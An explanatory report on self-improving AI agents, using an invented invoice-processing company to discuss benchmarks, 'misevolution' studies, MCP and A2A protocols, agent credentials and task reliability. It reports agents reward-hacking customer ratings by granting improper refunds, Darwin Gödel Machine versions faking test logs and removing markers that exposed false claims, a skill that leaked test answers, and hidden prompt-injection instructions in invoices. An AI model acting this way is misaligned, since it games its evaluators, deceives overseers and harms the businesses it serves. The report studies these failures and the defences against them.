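The extra computing helped most on hard questions, where accuracy rose from 8.4 to 17.4 per cent, compared with a rise from 94.4 to 96.6 per cent on easy ones. The invoice company would waste money if it used 20 times as much computing on each of its 240,000 monthly steps, but it might use that much on the few invoices that are difficult for the agent.

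If the new version of a self-optimising system makes five attempts at each task and the old version made one, the new version may score higher only because it used more computing. To find out whether the system has learned anything, its owner has to give both versions the same amount of computing.

### Skills written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much skills help an agent and whether it can write its own. The tasks come from fields such as finance, science, software and office work, and an automatic test checks whether the agent succeeded.

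In the first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, skills written by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points across seven combinations of model and harness. Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. In the current version, which has 87 tasks and 18 combinations, human-written skills raise the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, a gain of 16.6 points. Li and colleagues tested model-written skills with three of these combinations, and all three did worse with them than with no skills.

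| Agent | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The procedure changed along with the models, so the larger losses aren't evidence that newer models write worse skills. In the first version, the researchers told the agent to write down useful procedures before it solved the task. In the current one, the agent writes skills in one session, and a fresh copy with no memory of that session attempts the task.

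Li and colleagues read a small selection of runs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills, so their content cannot explain those results. With Claude Code, both sessions shared one working environment, and in one case writing the skills used up the time for the task. When agents did use the skills, they sometimes adopted a bad assumption from them. One skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a program that converted the units. Two runs used the program without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. However, the researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example is less clear-cut.

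The clearest success for a model-written skill was misleading because the skill listed the exact items that the test would check. The model had written the skill inside the test environment, and it would be little use on other tasks.

In this experiment the model writes a skill without first trying it and seeing the result, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent adds to its library without an evaluator. Most methods that try to close the gap with human-written skills add this feedback. Chen and colleagues describe SkillAxe, which evaluates a skill and uses the results to refine it, and SkillRevise, which revises an imperfect skill using a record of the agent's work. Skill-R1 uses reinforcement learning to improve skills without changing the model that does the tasks, and SkillMaster trains the agent itself to create, refine and select them.

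It is hard to tell which of these methods works best because the benchmark has changed. SkillRevise used an earlier set of 86 tasks, of which 79 remain, some with different instructions or skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which presents another method for improving skills, uses the current set of 87. According to that paper, its scores are not directly comparable with those reported for SkillRevise and another method, CoEvoSkills.

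The gain of 16.6 points from human-written skills is probably higher than a company would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and chose skills from the best quarter of those available. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance fell substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and fell again when irrelevant skills were included with the useful ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, calls for independent replication on other benchmarks before anyone treats the patterns as settled.

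A bigger skill library isn't always better. In the current SkillsBench results, tasks with two or three human-written skills gained 19.0 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Very long skill documents brought almost no benefit, though only five tasks had them. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the human-written skills made results worse, for example because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. If the invoice agent adds a skill every month and never removes one, it may eventually handle freight worse than it did with fewer skills.

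### Improvement by luck

Even a good test can produce a false improvement if the loop uses it to choose among many versions. Suppose, in an invented example, that the invoice agent gets 90 per cent of invoices right. Its loop drafts 20 new versions of the instructions, and none of them makes any real difference. The loop scores each version on 200 old invoices with known answers. With true accuracy p and n test invoices, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is:

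√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

One version will score about 90 per cent, give or take a few points. But the loop picks the highest of 20 scores, and if the versions' errors are independent, that score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors, or about 4 points, above the true value. The winner therefore appears to get 94 per cent right. The accounts manager would expect 800 fewer mistakes a month on 20,000 invoices, but the number of mistakes would not fall.

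The versions' errors are rarely independent because similar versions of one agent fail on many of the same invoices, so the false gain will usually be below 4 points. If all 20 versions fail on the same 20 difficult invoices, for example, they all score 90 per cent and none looks better than the others. Testing more versions on the same invoices increases the false gain. A loop that tries 20 versions a month on the same 200 invoices will have tried 240 after a year. If their errors were independent, the best of 240 equally good versions would look between 5 and 6 points better than it is.

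Fresh test data removes this false gain. After the loop chooses a winner on the first 200 invoices, the company scores that version once on 200 others that the loop has never used. The lucky score came from a chance match between the winner's answers and the first set of invoices, and there is no reason for that match to recur, so the winner will score 90 per cent on average on the second set.

Fresh data removes the bias but not the chance variation. A score of 90 per cent on 200 invoices still has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the company couldn't tell a real improvement to 92 per cent from luck. It would need nearly 1,600 invoices for each version to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 2 points. It could use fewer if it ran both versions on the same invoices and looked only at those where the results differed.

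Data also stops being fresh once it affects a choice. If the first winner fails on the second set and the company keeps trying other candidates until one passes, it is again picking a lucky score. The same happens when a loop checks every proposed change against the same held-out tasks. The company has plenty of new invoices, but someone has to establish the right answer for each. At three minutes an invoice, a set of 200 takes a clerk ten hours.

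### Misevolution

A version that wins by luck is usually harmless, since it works about as well as the one it replaces. But a system can also learn harmful behaviour through self-optimisation. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for cases in which a system's own learning leads to unintended and sometimes harmful behaviour, even without an attacker. They looked for it in changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps one or more agents follow to do a task).

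The experiment closest to ordinary office work concerns a customer-service agent that learns from ratings. Suppose a customer demands a refund for shoes after wearing them for six months. Company policy forbids this, but the agent pays anyway, the customer gives it five stars, and the system saves the case in memory as a success. A week later, another customer complains about a late parcel without asking for money. The memory search returns the earlier case, so the agent offers a refund. This customer is pleased too, and the system saves a second success that involves a refund. When the agent only explains the policy, customers give it three stars, and the system doesn't save those cases as successes. The average rating rises every week, but the system doesn't use the accounts that show what the refunds cost.

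Shao and colleagues observed this in a simulation of 100 customer conversations, using the model Qwen2.5-72B. After every ten conversations, they gave the agent ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed steady until the 50th conversation but was much worse by the 60th. According to their logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund in between and received a high rating. Each of the ten test requests counts for 10 percentage points, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, but the logs make the cause fairly clear.

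They call this "deployment-time reward hacking", because the agent raises its score during use, with no further training. It is similar to, but milder than, what happened when some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed their false claims. The service agent earns its ratings by giving away the company's money, without tampering with the ratings themselves.

To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and the feedback on them, and then a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good feedback before, and the model told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the organisation without the history, but with it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so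 in more than 60 per cent of cases. Because the researchers wrote the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, the figure measures how readily a model follows misleading experience, not how often such experience builds up in a real business.

The invoice company could easily train its own agent on misleading experience if it scored the agent on how few complaints suppliers make. Suppliers will complain if they are paid too little but may say nothing if they are paid too much, so the agent will learn to pay disputed amounts in full.

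### Changes to code, tools and weights

The other experiments mostly test whether a system still refuses harmful requests after it has changed itself to do ordinary work better. In one, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved notes on useful strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful software. It refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. Because they only compared notes with no notes, part of the drop may have come from giving the agent any long text about completing programming tasks.

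In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds optimising the steps that an agent follows to write code. In the best version, the agent makes three attempts at each task and a final step chooses among them. The agent refused 36.3 per cent of harmful requests before the change and 5.6 per cent after it. The researchers found that the final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one. The chance that three independent attempts would all be refusals is 4.8 per cent (0.363³), which is close to the measured rate. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is only a rough explanation, but it shows how a sensible way to improve quality can remove most refusals.

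To test the tools that agents make, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and led the agent to write a small tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive that might try to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in the second task 65.5 per cent of the time on average. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 56 per cent, but it also served as the judge, and it beat the next-best models by only one case.

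In a related test, researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and checked whether agents using six different models would turn the projects into tools. The model that refused most often did so 7.3 per cent of the time.

Changes to the weights caused a slower decline. Every model the researchers tested was less safe after training on tasks it had generated for itself. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model writes programming problems and learns by solving them. Its safety score gradually fell over 200 training steps, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which had practised operating a computer, no longer refused harmful instructions it had refused before, and it stopped avoiding fraudulent websites.

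The researchers also tried simple remedies. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules. For outside tools and the workflow's final step, they added an instruction to consider safety. For the weights, they gave the model a short round of extra safety training.

| What the researchers measured | Before the change | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with notes: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
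| Misleading histories: harmful choices, average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter model: safe responses | Above 62.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |

None of these remedies restored the original behaviour. The reminder worked best against outside tools with hidden malicious code. It raised one model's refusal rate from 7.3 to 69.0 per cent, but the agent still accepted almost a third of the dangerous projects. Shao and colleagues also suggest scanning each new tool for faults and having a model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting, but they didn't test this.

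Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about reminders in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a later report from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They assessed newer models and examined agents that expand their own memory and tools. They conclude that reward hacking and unsafe reuse of tools persist at "non-negligible" levels, and that safety reminders and similar instructions give only superficial protection. Several of the earlier researchers work at the laboratory, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

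### From the laboratory to a working business

These experiments show that ordinary learning can cause harm without an attacker. They can't show how common this is in working businesses, because the customers were simulated, the researchers wrote many of the cases, and most of the tests used requests that an accounts department would seldom receive. Liu and colleagues also monitored agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reported that taking part may not make them less safe. This result is more reassuring than the laboratory ones and comes from a setting closer to real use, but posting on a social network is very different from paying suppliers.

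The harm could be smaller or larger in a working system than in a laboratory one. A company can cap the size of each refund, and its auditors may notice if the total doubles. But its agent may run for years, whereas the simulation lasted 100 conversations, so one bad case has more chances to become a habit. Products that learn from user reactions, such as Cursor's code suggestions, rely on the same broad kind of evaluator as the refund agent. The experiments are a reason to check whether users accept suggestions that later turn out to be wrong, but they are not evidence that this has happened at Cursor.

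A company can run a version of Shao and colleagues' before-and-after test on its own agent. The invoice company could keep a set of cases that the agent must refuse or hand to a person, such as an emailed request to send a supplier's payments to a new bank account. It would test the agent on these cases after every change and keep the results out of the score that the loop optimises. Otherwise the loop could improve the agent's results on those cases while the agent got worse at handling similar ones.

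## How does an AI system operate other computers?

A language model produces only text, so other software, called the harness, has to turn that text into a payment, an email or a database search. The harness can do this in four main ways: pass on a tool call, run code the model has written, operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, or send a message to another agent.

A tool call usually goes to an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program accepts from another. An accounting system might accept one request to fetch an order and another to schedule a payment. Each request has a fixed form, so the system can reject a payment request with no amount before acting on it.

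Running code suits work with many similar items. To compare 3,000 delivery records with their orders, the model can write one short program instead of making 3,000 calls. The program takes very little computing per record, but a mistake in it can affect thousands of records.

Some systems, such as a supplier's website designed for people, have no API that the company can use, but the agent can operate them through the screen. The harness takes a picture of the screen, and the model returns an action, such as clicking on a certain point or typing a date. The harness performs the action and takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Some agents read the text and buttons from the web page's code instead of a picture. A task takes many steps with either method.

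Suppose, using invented figures, that entering a payment on screen takes 15 steps of four seconds each, while entering it with a tool call takes two seconds. Entering 20,000 payments a month would then take about 333 hours of machine time on screen and 11 hours with tool calls.

| Route | Reliability | Speed and cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | High while the interface stays the same | Fast and cheap | A named action with exact values |
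| Running code | The same every time, including any mistakes | Very cheap for large batches | The program and its output, but each action only if the program logs it |
| Operating a screen | Lowest, because a pop-up or a redesigned page can mislead the model | Slow and expensive | Pictures and clicks, while the other system may log an ordinary user's visit |
| Message to another agent | Depends on the other agent | Anything from seconds to days | The messages and the outcome, but not how the other agent worked |

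Auditors use the record to find wrong payments, and a self-optimising system's improvement loop uses it to diagnose failures, so a poor record hampers both. The accounting system's log is better evidence than the agent's own, provided the agent can't edit it. An agent's own log can be false. For example, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a fake log of tests it had never run.

### One invoice, message by message

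Suppose that the agent receives the invoice for £1,040, which includes £40 for freight on a £1,000 order. The harness gives the model the standing instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of the available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to use, and the harness turns this into a request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
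    "name": "get_purchase_order",
    "arguments": { "order_number": "PO-4471" }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the message format, and the "id" lets the harness match the reply to the request. A real request also includes technical details such as the protocol version.

Before sending the request, the harness checks that the tool exists, that the values have the right form and that the agent is allowed to use the tool. It then attaches a credential, which need not appear in the model's input. The accounting system runs its own checks on the credential and values, then returns the order, which is for £1,000 of goods, with the buyer paying for freight. The harness adds this reply to the model's input. The model then determines that £1,040 is correct and writes a request to schedule the payment.

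If that request contains a date in the past, the accounting system can return an error message requiring a future date, and the model can correct it and try again. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a widely used connection standard, separates errors like this from faults in the request itself, such as the name of a tool that doesn't exist. It recommends passing the first type of error to the model, which can often fix it but is less likely to recover from the second.

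A lost reply is harder to deal with. If the connection breaks after the agent tries to schedule a payment, the harness can't tell whether the accounting system received the request. Sending it again may pay the supplier twice, and not sending it may leave the supplier unpaid. The current version of the standard requires a client that retries after a broken connection to send a new request with a new id (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes), so the id can't reveal the duplicate. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that protection against repeated actions "is not directly enforced by MCP". The accounting system has to provide it, for example by refusing a second payment with the same invoice number. If one reply in 2,000 went missing, the invoice company would need this protection about ten times a month.

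### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting an agent to other systems. Without such a standard, the company's programmers would have to write a separate connection for each of the half-dozen systems that the agent uses. The agent's harness contains an MCP client, which sends requests, and each outside system has an MCP server in front of it, which receives them.

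The client first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the values the tool needs. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, so a programmer doesn't have to write a rule for every case. The client then sends a call like the one above, and the server returns a result, often as text for the model and structured data that a program can check.

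The current version, dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions, in which a server remembered earlier requests from the same connection. Each request now contains everything the server needs to process it. If a task takes several calls, the server can return a reference, such as a draft payment number, and the model includes it in later calls. Under the specification, knowing the reference should not be enough to use it, and the server should check the caller's permission every time.

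A server can also pause a call to request more information or confirmation. For example, the accounting system could ask for a person's approval of a £30,000 payment, and the client would then repeat the call with the answer attached. The MCP specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it does not prescribe how people take part. With so many requests a month, a person at the invoice company would in practice see only the kinds of call the company had selected.

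Clients must treat a server's labels for its own tools as untrusted unless they trust the server. A tool that an unfamiliar server labels "read-only" may still change or delete data.

MCP is now widely used. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though this isn't a count of users because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly. Anthropic contributed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed in December 2025 with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A group of core maintainers helps decide which changes go into each version. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) schedules new versions for every March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

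### Agent2Agent

MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers exchanges between agents. A company's agent might use it to contact a supplier's agent, which can ask questions back and take two days to reply. Google released A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation (Bhagwat, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, 2026). In August 2026 it moved to the same foundation as MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

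The Agentic AI Foundation's guide for developers describes the four main objects defined in version 1.0 of A2A. An agent card gives an agent's identity, abilities and address, and explains how others can prove their identity to it. A task is a piece of work with its own number, status and history. Messages carry text, files or data between agents, and an artifact is what a task produces.

Suppose the invoice agent needs to find out why a supplier charged £40 for freight. It reads the card of the supplier's agent, finds that it answers billing questions and sends it a message. The supplier's agent opens a task, whose status goes from "submitted" to "working". If the supplier's agent needs the order number, the status becomes "input-required" until the invoice agent supplies it. The task ends as "completed", with the delivery terms as its artifact, or as "failed" or "canceled". Bhagwat counts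 eight possible states. The invoice agent can check the status from time to time, and it can request a list of its tasks if it loses the task's number.

The agents do not have to reveal their instructions, tools or reasoning to each other. This is sensible between two companies, but it means the invoice company can keep a complete record of the exchange and still not know how the supplier's agent reached its answer. The card also needs checking, because anyone can write one. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". A valid digital signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the supplier's answers are true.

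The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*). Supporting a standard is easier than using it every day, so this figure is a poor measure of how many companies' agents exchange work through A2A.

### Whose credentials does the agent use?

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's password. The accounting system then records the agent's payments as the employee's, even if the employee was on holiday. Fisher (2026) discusses such practices in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical guidance for government and industry. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, a report by the Japanese news site @IT, explains that shared passwords make it hard to establish who acted, which matters most in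 areas such as financial transactions and medical records. Fisher's post also warns about keys that stay valid for a long time and agents that receive all of a user's permissions. An agent with too much access might delete data, or find a forgotten credential and use it to reach other systems.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and record who it acts for. The agent then receives a token, a string of characters that gives it particular permissions for a limited time. At the invoice company, a token might allow the agent to read purchase orders for the accounts department for 15 minutes.

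The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how this works under MCP, where authorisation is optional. It uses OAuth, the same family of standards that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. When an agent acts for a user, the process has these steps:

1. The client contacts the accounting server without a token. The server refuses, and tells the client where to find the authorisation server and usually which permissions it needs.
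2. The client asks the authorisation server for those permissions, and a person signs in and approves them.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for the accounting server only.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the accounting server checks it each time.

The accounting server must reject tokens meant for other systems and must not pass tokens on. Otherwise, a dishonest supplier's server could collect the agent's token and use it to enter the accounting system.

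A permission can be very narrow. The specification's own example separates reading files from writing them. For payments, a company needs a third level in between, which the accounting system has to define:

| Level | What the invoice agent can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up orders, deliveries and suppliers | It discloses prices or bank details |
| Propose | Draft a payment that waits for approval | A clerk approves a bad draft |
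| Execute | Release the payment | The money leaves the company |

A company could let the agent execute payments of up to £2,000 to bank accounts already in the supplier register, and only propose other payments. An agent that can both read confidential contracts and send email can leak the contracts, even though read access alone looks harmless. The company therefore has to consider the agent's permissions together as well as separately.

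Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, which is useful because requests with a stolen token look legitimate to the server (Model Context Protocol security guidance, 2026). Many clients also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens, so a company that wants to cut off an agent has to cancel the refresh token too. Expiry is no defence if the thief can make tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The guidelines that NIST (2026) completed in September therefore cover the protection of signing keys as well as token lifetimes, cancellation and logs.

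### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project began in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which lists questions for industry. These include how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict them, and how to link its actions to the person who authorised them. The project received more than 600 responses.

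In October, Booth (2026) presented ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to cancel. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The model's judgement should also never determine what the agent is allowed to do.

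These principles are a starting point. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet all of them, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. In late 2026 the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre that runs the project, still invited comments on its scope. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

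The February paper also postponed the question of agents from untrusted outside sources, which may well include a supplier's agent. Chains of agents are another gap. If the invoice agent calls on a second agent for help and the second calls on a third, the accounting system must be able to check whether the company's permission extends to the third. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, points out that NIST treats this as an open question.

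### When outside text looks like an instruction

A model receives its owner's instructions, a supplier's email and the replies from its tools as text in the same context. Developers label each part and train models to give the owner's instructions priority, which makes models likely to do so but does not guarantee it. Language models have no separation between instructions and data as dependable as that available in ordinary software. For example, a database program can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that it never runs the name as a command, whatever the name contains.

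Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice with a sentence that tells the agent to use a different bank account. The sentence could be in white letters on a white background so that a clerk wouldn't see it. The fraudster doesn't need access to the accounting system because the agent has it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing its authority.

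An honest supplier can cause the same problem. If its email footer asks customers to pay all invoices within seven days, the agent may do so even though the contract allows 30.

A company can filter out suspicious text or add a warning to the agent's instructions. Both help, but neither catches everything, and NIST's position is that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The more dependable protections still work after the model has been fooled:

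- The agent has no permission to change the supplier register, so a request to replace a bank account fails.
- Code outside the model compares the account on every payment with the register.
- One model, without any tools, reads the invoice and fills in a form with the amount, date and order number. The agent that makes payments sees only the form.
- A clerk confirms new bank details by calling a number that the company already had.

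The form removes any hidden instructions, but it also removes the supplier's explanation. The company could give the explanation to a separate agent that can only draft replies.

Permissions can fail even after a server blocks a request. When an MCP server refuses a request because the agent lacks a permission, the specification recommends that a client acting for a user ask for that permission. A hidden instruction that the accounting system has just blocked can therefore reappear as a request on a clerk's screen. According to @IT, NIST's August post compares frequent approval requests to the login prompts that people accept without reading, and gives the example of a "flight plan", a range of actions that people approve in advance. A client that works without a user may stop when the server refuses, which is the safer setting for an agent that pays suppliers.

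None of these measures stops an action the agent is allowed to take. If the agent relies on a false delivery note, it can pay a registered supplier £1,040 for goods that have not arrived, without exceeding any limit. The limits cap how much the company can lose on one payment or in one day.

### When the system can change its own reach

All of these protections depend on somebody having decided what the agent can reach, and on that decision still holding. A self-optimising system can undermine this if its improvement loop is allowed to add tools or permissions. Suppose the invoice agent is refused 300 times in a month because it can't edit the supplier register. The loop would treat these refusals as failures with a common cause, and the obvious fix would be to request permission to edit. The agent's score would improve because more invoices would go through without a clerk, but the refusals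 may include the fraudulent requests that the limit was there to stop.

Permissions also tend to accumulate. When an MCP client asks for a new permission, it normally requests its earlier ones again to avoid losing them. Each request may be reasonable, but after a year the agent may hold permissions that nobody would have granted together. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should update its rules when an agent gains new tools, and how sensitive the data becomes once the agent can combine it. SpruceID, an identity company, suggested in its comments to NIST that an agent should send requests for more access to a person or another authorised agent, and that each request should be understandable on its own. However, the other agent's approval isn't an independent check if both agents are part of the same improvement loop.

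New tools bring in more outside text. The model reads a tool's description when it decides what to use, so whoever writes the description can influence the agent before it makes any calls. A tool that the agent writes itself may be riskier if it runs inside the harness, because it may be able to use all the harness's credentials. A company can reduce this risk by running new tools in an isolated environment with only the credentials it has approved for them.

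Memory creates a different problem, because a misleading sentence that gets into the agent's notes outlasts the task. Suppose a supplier's email includes the sentence "our customers always pay freight without a query", and the agent pays. The model that evaluates the agent's work detects a quick payment and no complaint, so it saves a note: "Pay freight without checking the order's terms." The agent may then apply this to other suppliers' invoices. The supplier's claim now looks like the agent's own experience, and deleting the email doesn't remove it from the notes. Shao and colleagues found that reminding an agent to treat its notes with caution is weak protection.

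If each note lists the emails and documents it came from, the company can find and delete every note that relies on a dishonest supplier, along with any later notes or skills that the loop built on those notes. The company can also bar the loop from turning a supplier's statement into a general rule unless the company's own records confirm it.

The improvement loop should not be able to change the agent's permissions. The invoice company can keep its tokens, payment limits and supplier register in systems that the loop cannot edit. Even if the loop then rewrote every instruction the agent follows, the agent could not send money to a new bank account.

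## How much complex work can these systems automate at scale?

A long process succeeds only if every step succeeds, so an error rate that looks small for one step can be large for the whole. If an invoice needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently, the agent gets the whole invoice right with probability pⁿ. For the invoice company's 12 steps, with an illustrative 99 per cent for each:

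0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

The agent processes about 88.6 per cent of the 20,000 invoices correctly each month and gets about 2,270 wrong. If it completed each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it would get about 240 invoices wrong. To reduce that to 20 a month, it could make only one error in about 12,000 steps.

One weak step can cause many more failures. If 11 steps stay at 99 per cent but the comparison with delivery records drops to 95, about 720 more invoices fail each month. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey treats agents as chains in which any task with a low success rate limits the whole. He expects businesses to respond by building new sequences from tasks that AI does very reliably. The invoice company could do this by asking suppliers to send invoices as structured data, so that the agent no longer has to find the amounts in an email.

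### Checks and retries

A retry helps only if something detects the error first. The table shows the effect of checking every step and retrying once if the check finds an error. Each step still succeeds 99 per cent of the time at the first attempt, and the check never rejects correct work.

| Design | Wrong invoices that nobody notices | Invoices passed to a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2,270 | 0 |
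| Check catches 90% of errors, and the retry is independent | 240 | 20 |
| Check catches 50% of errors, and the retry is independent | 1,170 | Fewer than 10 |
| Check catches 90% of errors, but the retry repeats the mistake | 220 | 2,060 |

A good check with an independent retry helps about as much as making the agent ten times better. The third row is closer to what happens when a model checks its own work. In the last row, the agent misreads "carriage" the same way every time, so retrying doesn't help and a clerk must handle each case. A second attempt is more useful if it differs from the first, for example by using another model or fetching the document again.

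If errors at different steps aren't independent, fewer invoices can also go wrong. When each step succeeds on 99 per cent of invoices, only 200 invoices go wrong if every step fails on the same difficult ones, compared with 2,400 if no two errors fall on the same invoice. The company therefore can't work out its failure rate from the steps' success rates alone and has to measure it on finished invoices.

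Published results on repeated attempts leave a similar gap. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts were independent, its single-attempt score would be about 91 per cent. But if it always failed the remaining questions, that score would be 62.5 per cent, and retrying would not help.

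### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. It then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts this horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, but by March that year she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

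She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models now complete most of METR's tasks, so few are left that can be used to distinguish between strong models. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. It timed people on just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR has since warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. The problem seems to remain, since the full title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

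A 50 per cent success rate would be useless for paying suppliers, and horizons shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is then:

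success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under four hours. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9 per cent on tasks of about one minute. These figures are rough, but they show why a model that can finish a day's programming half the time can still be too unreliable to pay invoices unchecked.

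Horizons also look much shorter on real work. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the AI companies' own data show agents reaching 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours at 80 per cent, and extrapolations from it to newer models are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

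Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it would take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field may be as much as ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. That remainder may come from the kind of task, since a program must be able to score benchmark tasks, while real assignments are often vague. Naam's comparison also mixes different models and depends on his adjustments, so I trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

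### Partial credit and finished work

Some tests give partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is hard to tell from the score how much work a model can automate. An agent that gets 11 of the 12 steps right on every invoice would score 92 per cent without completing a single invoice. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, but IBTimes UK notes that this was on the partial-credit measure. A legal test in the same set of results is stricter, because a submission with even one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on its main measure. OpenAI said that Astra passed at more than twice Fable's rate, but a law firm can't work out from that ratio how often either model produces usable work.

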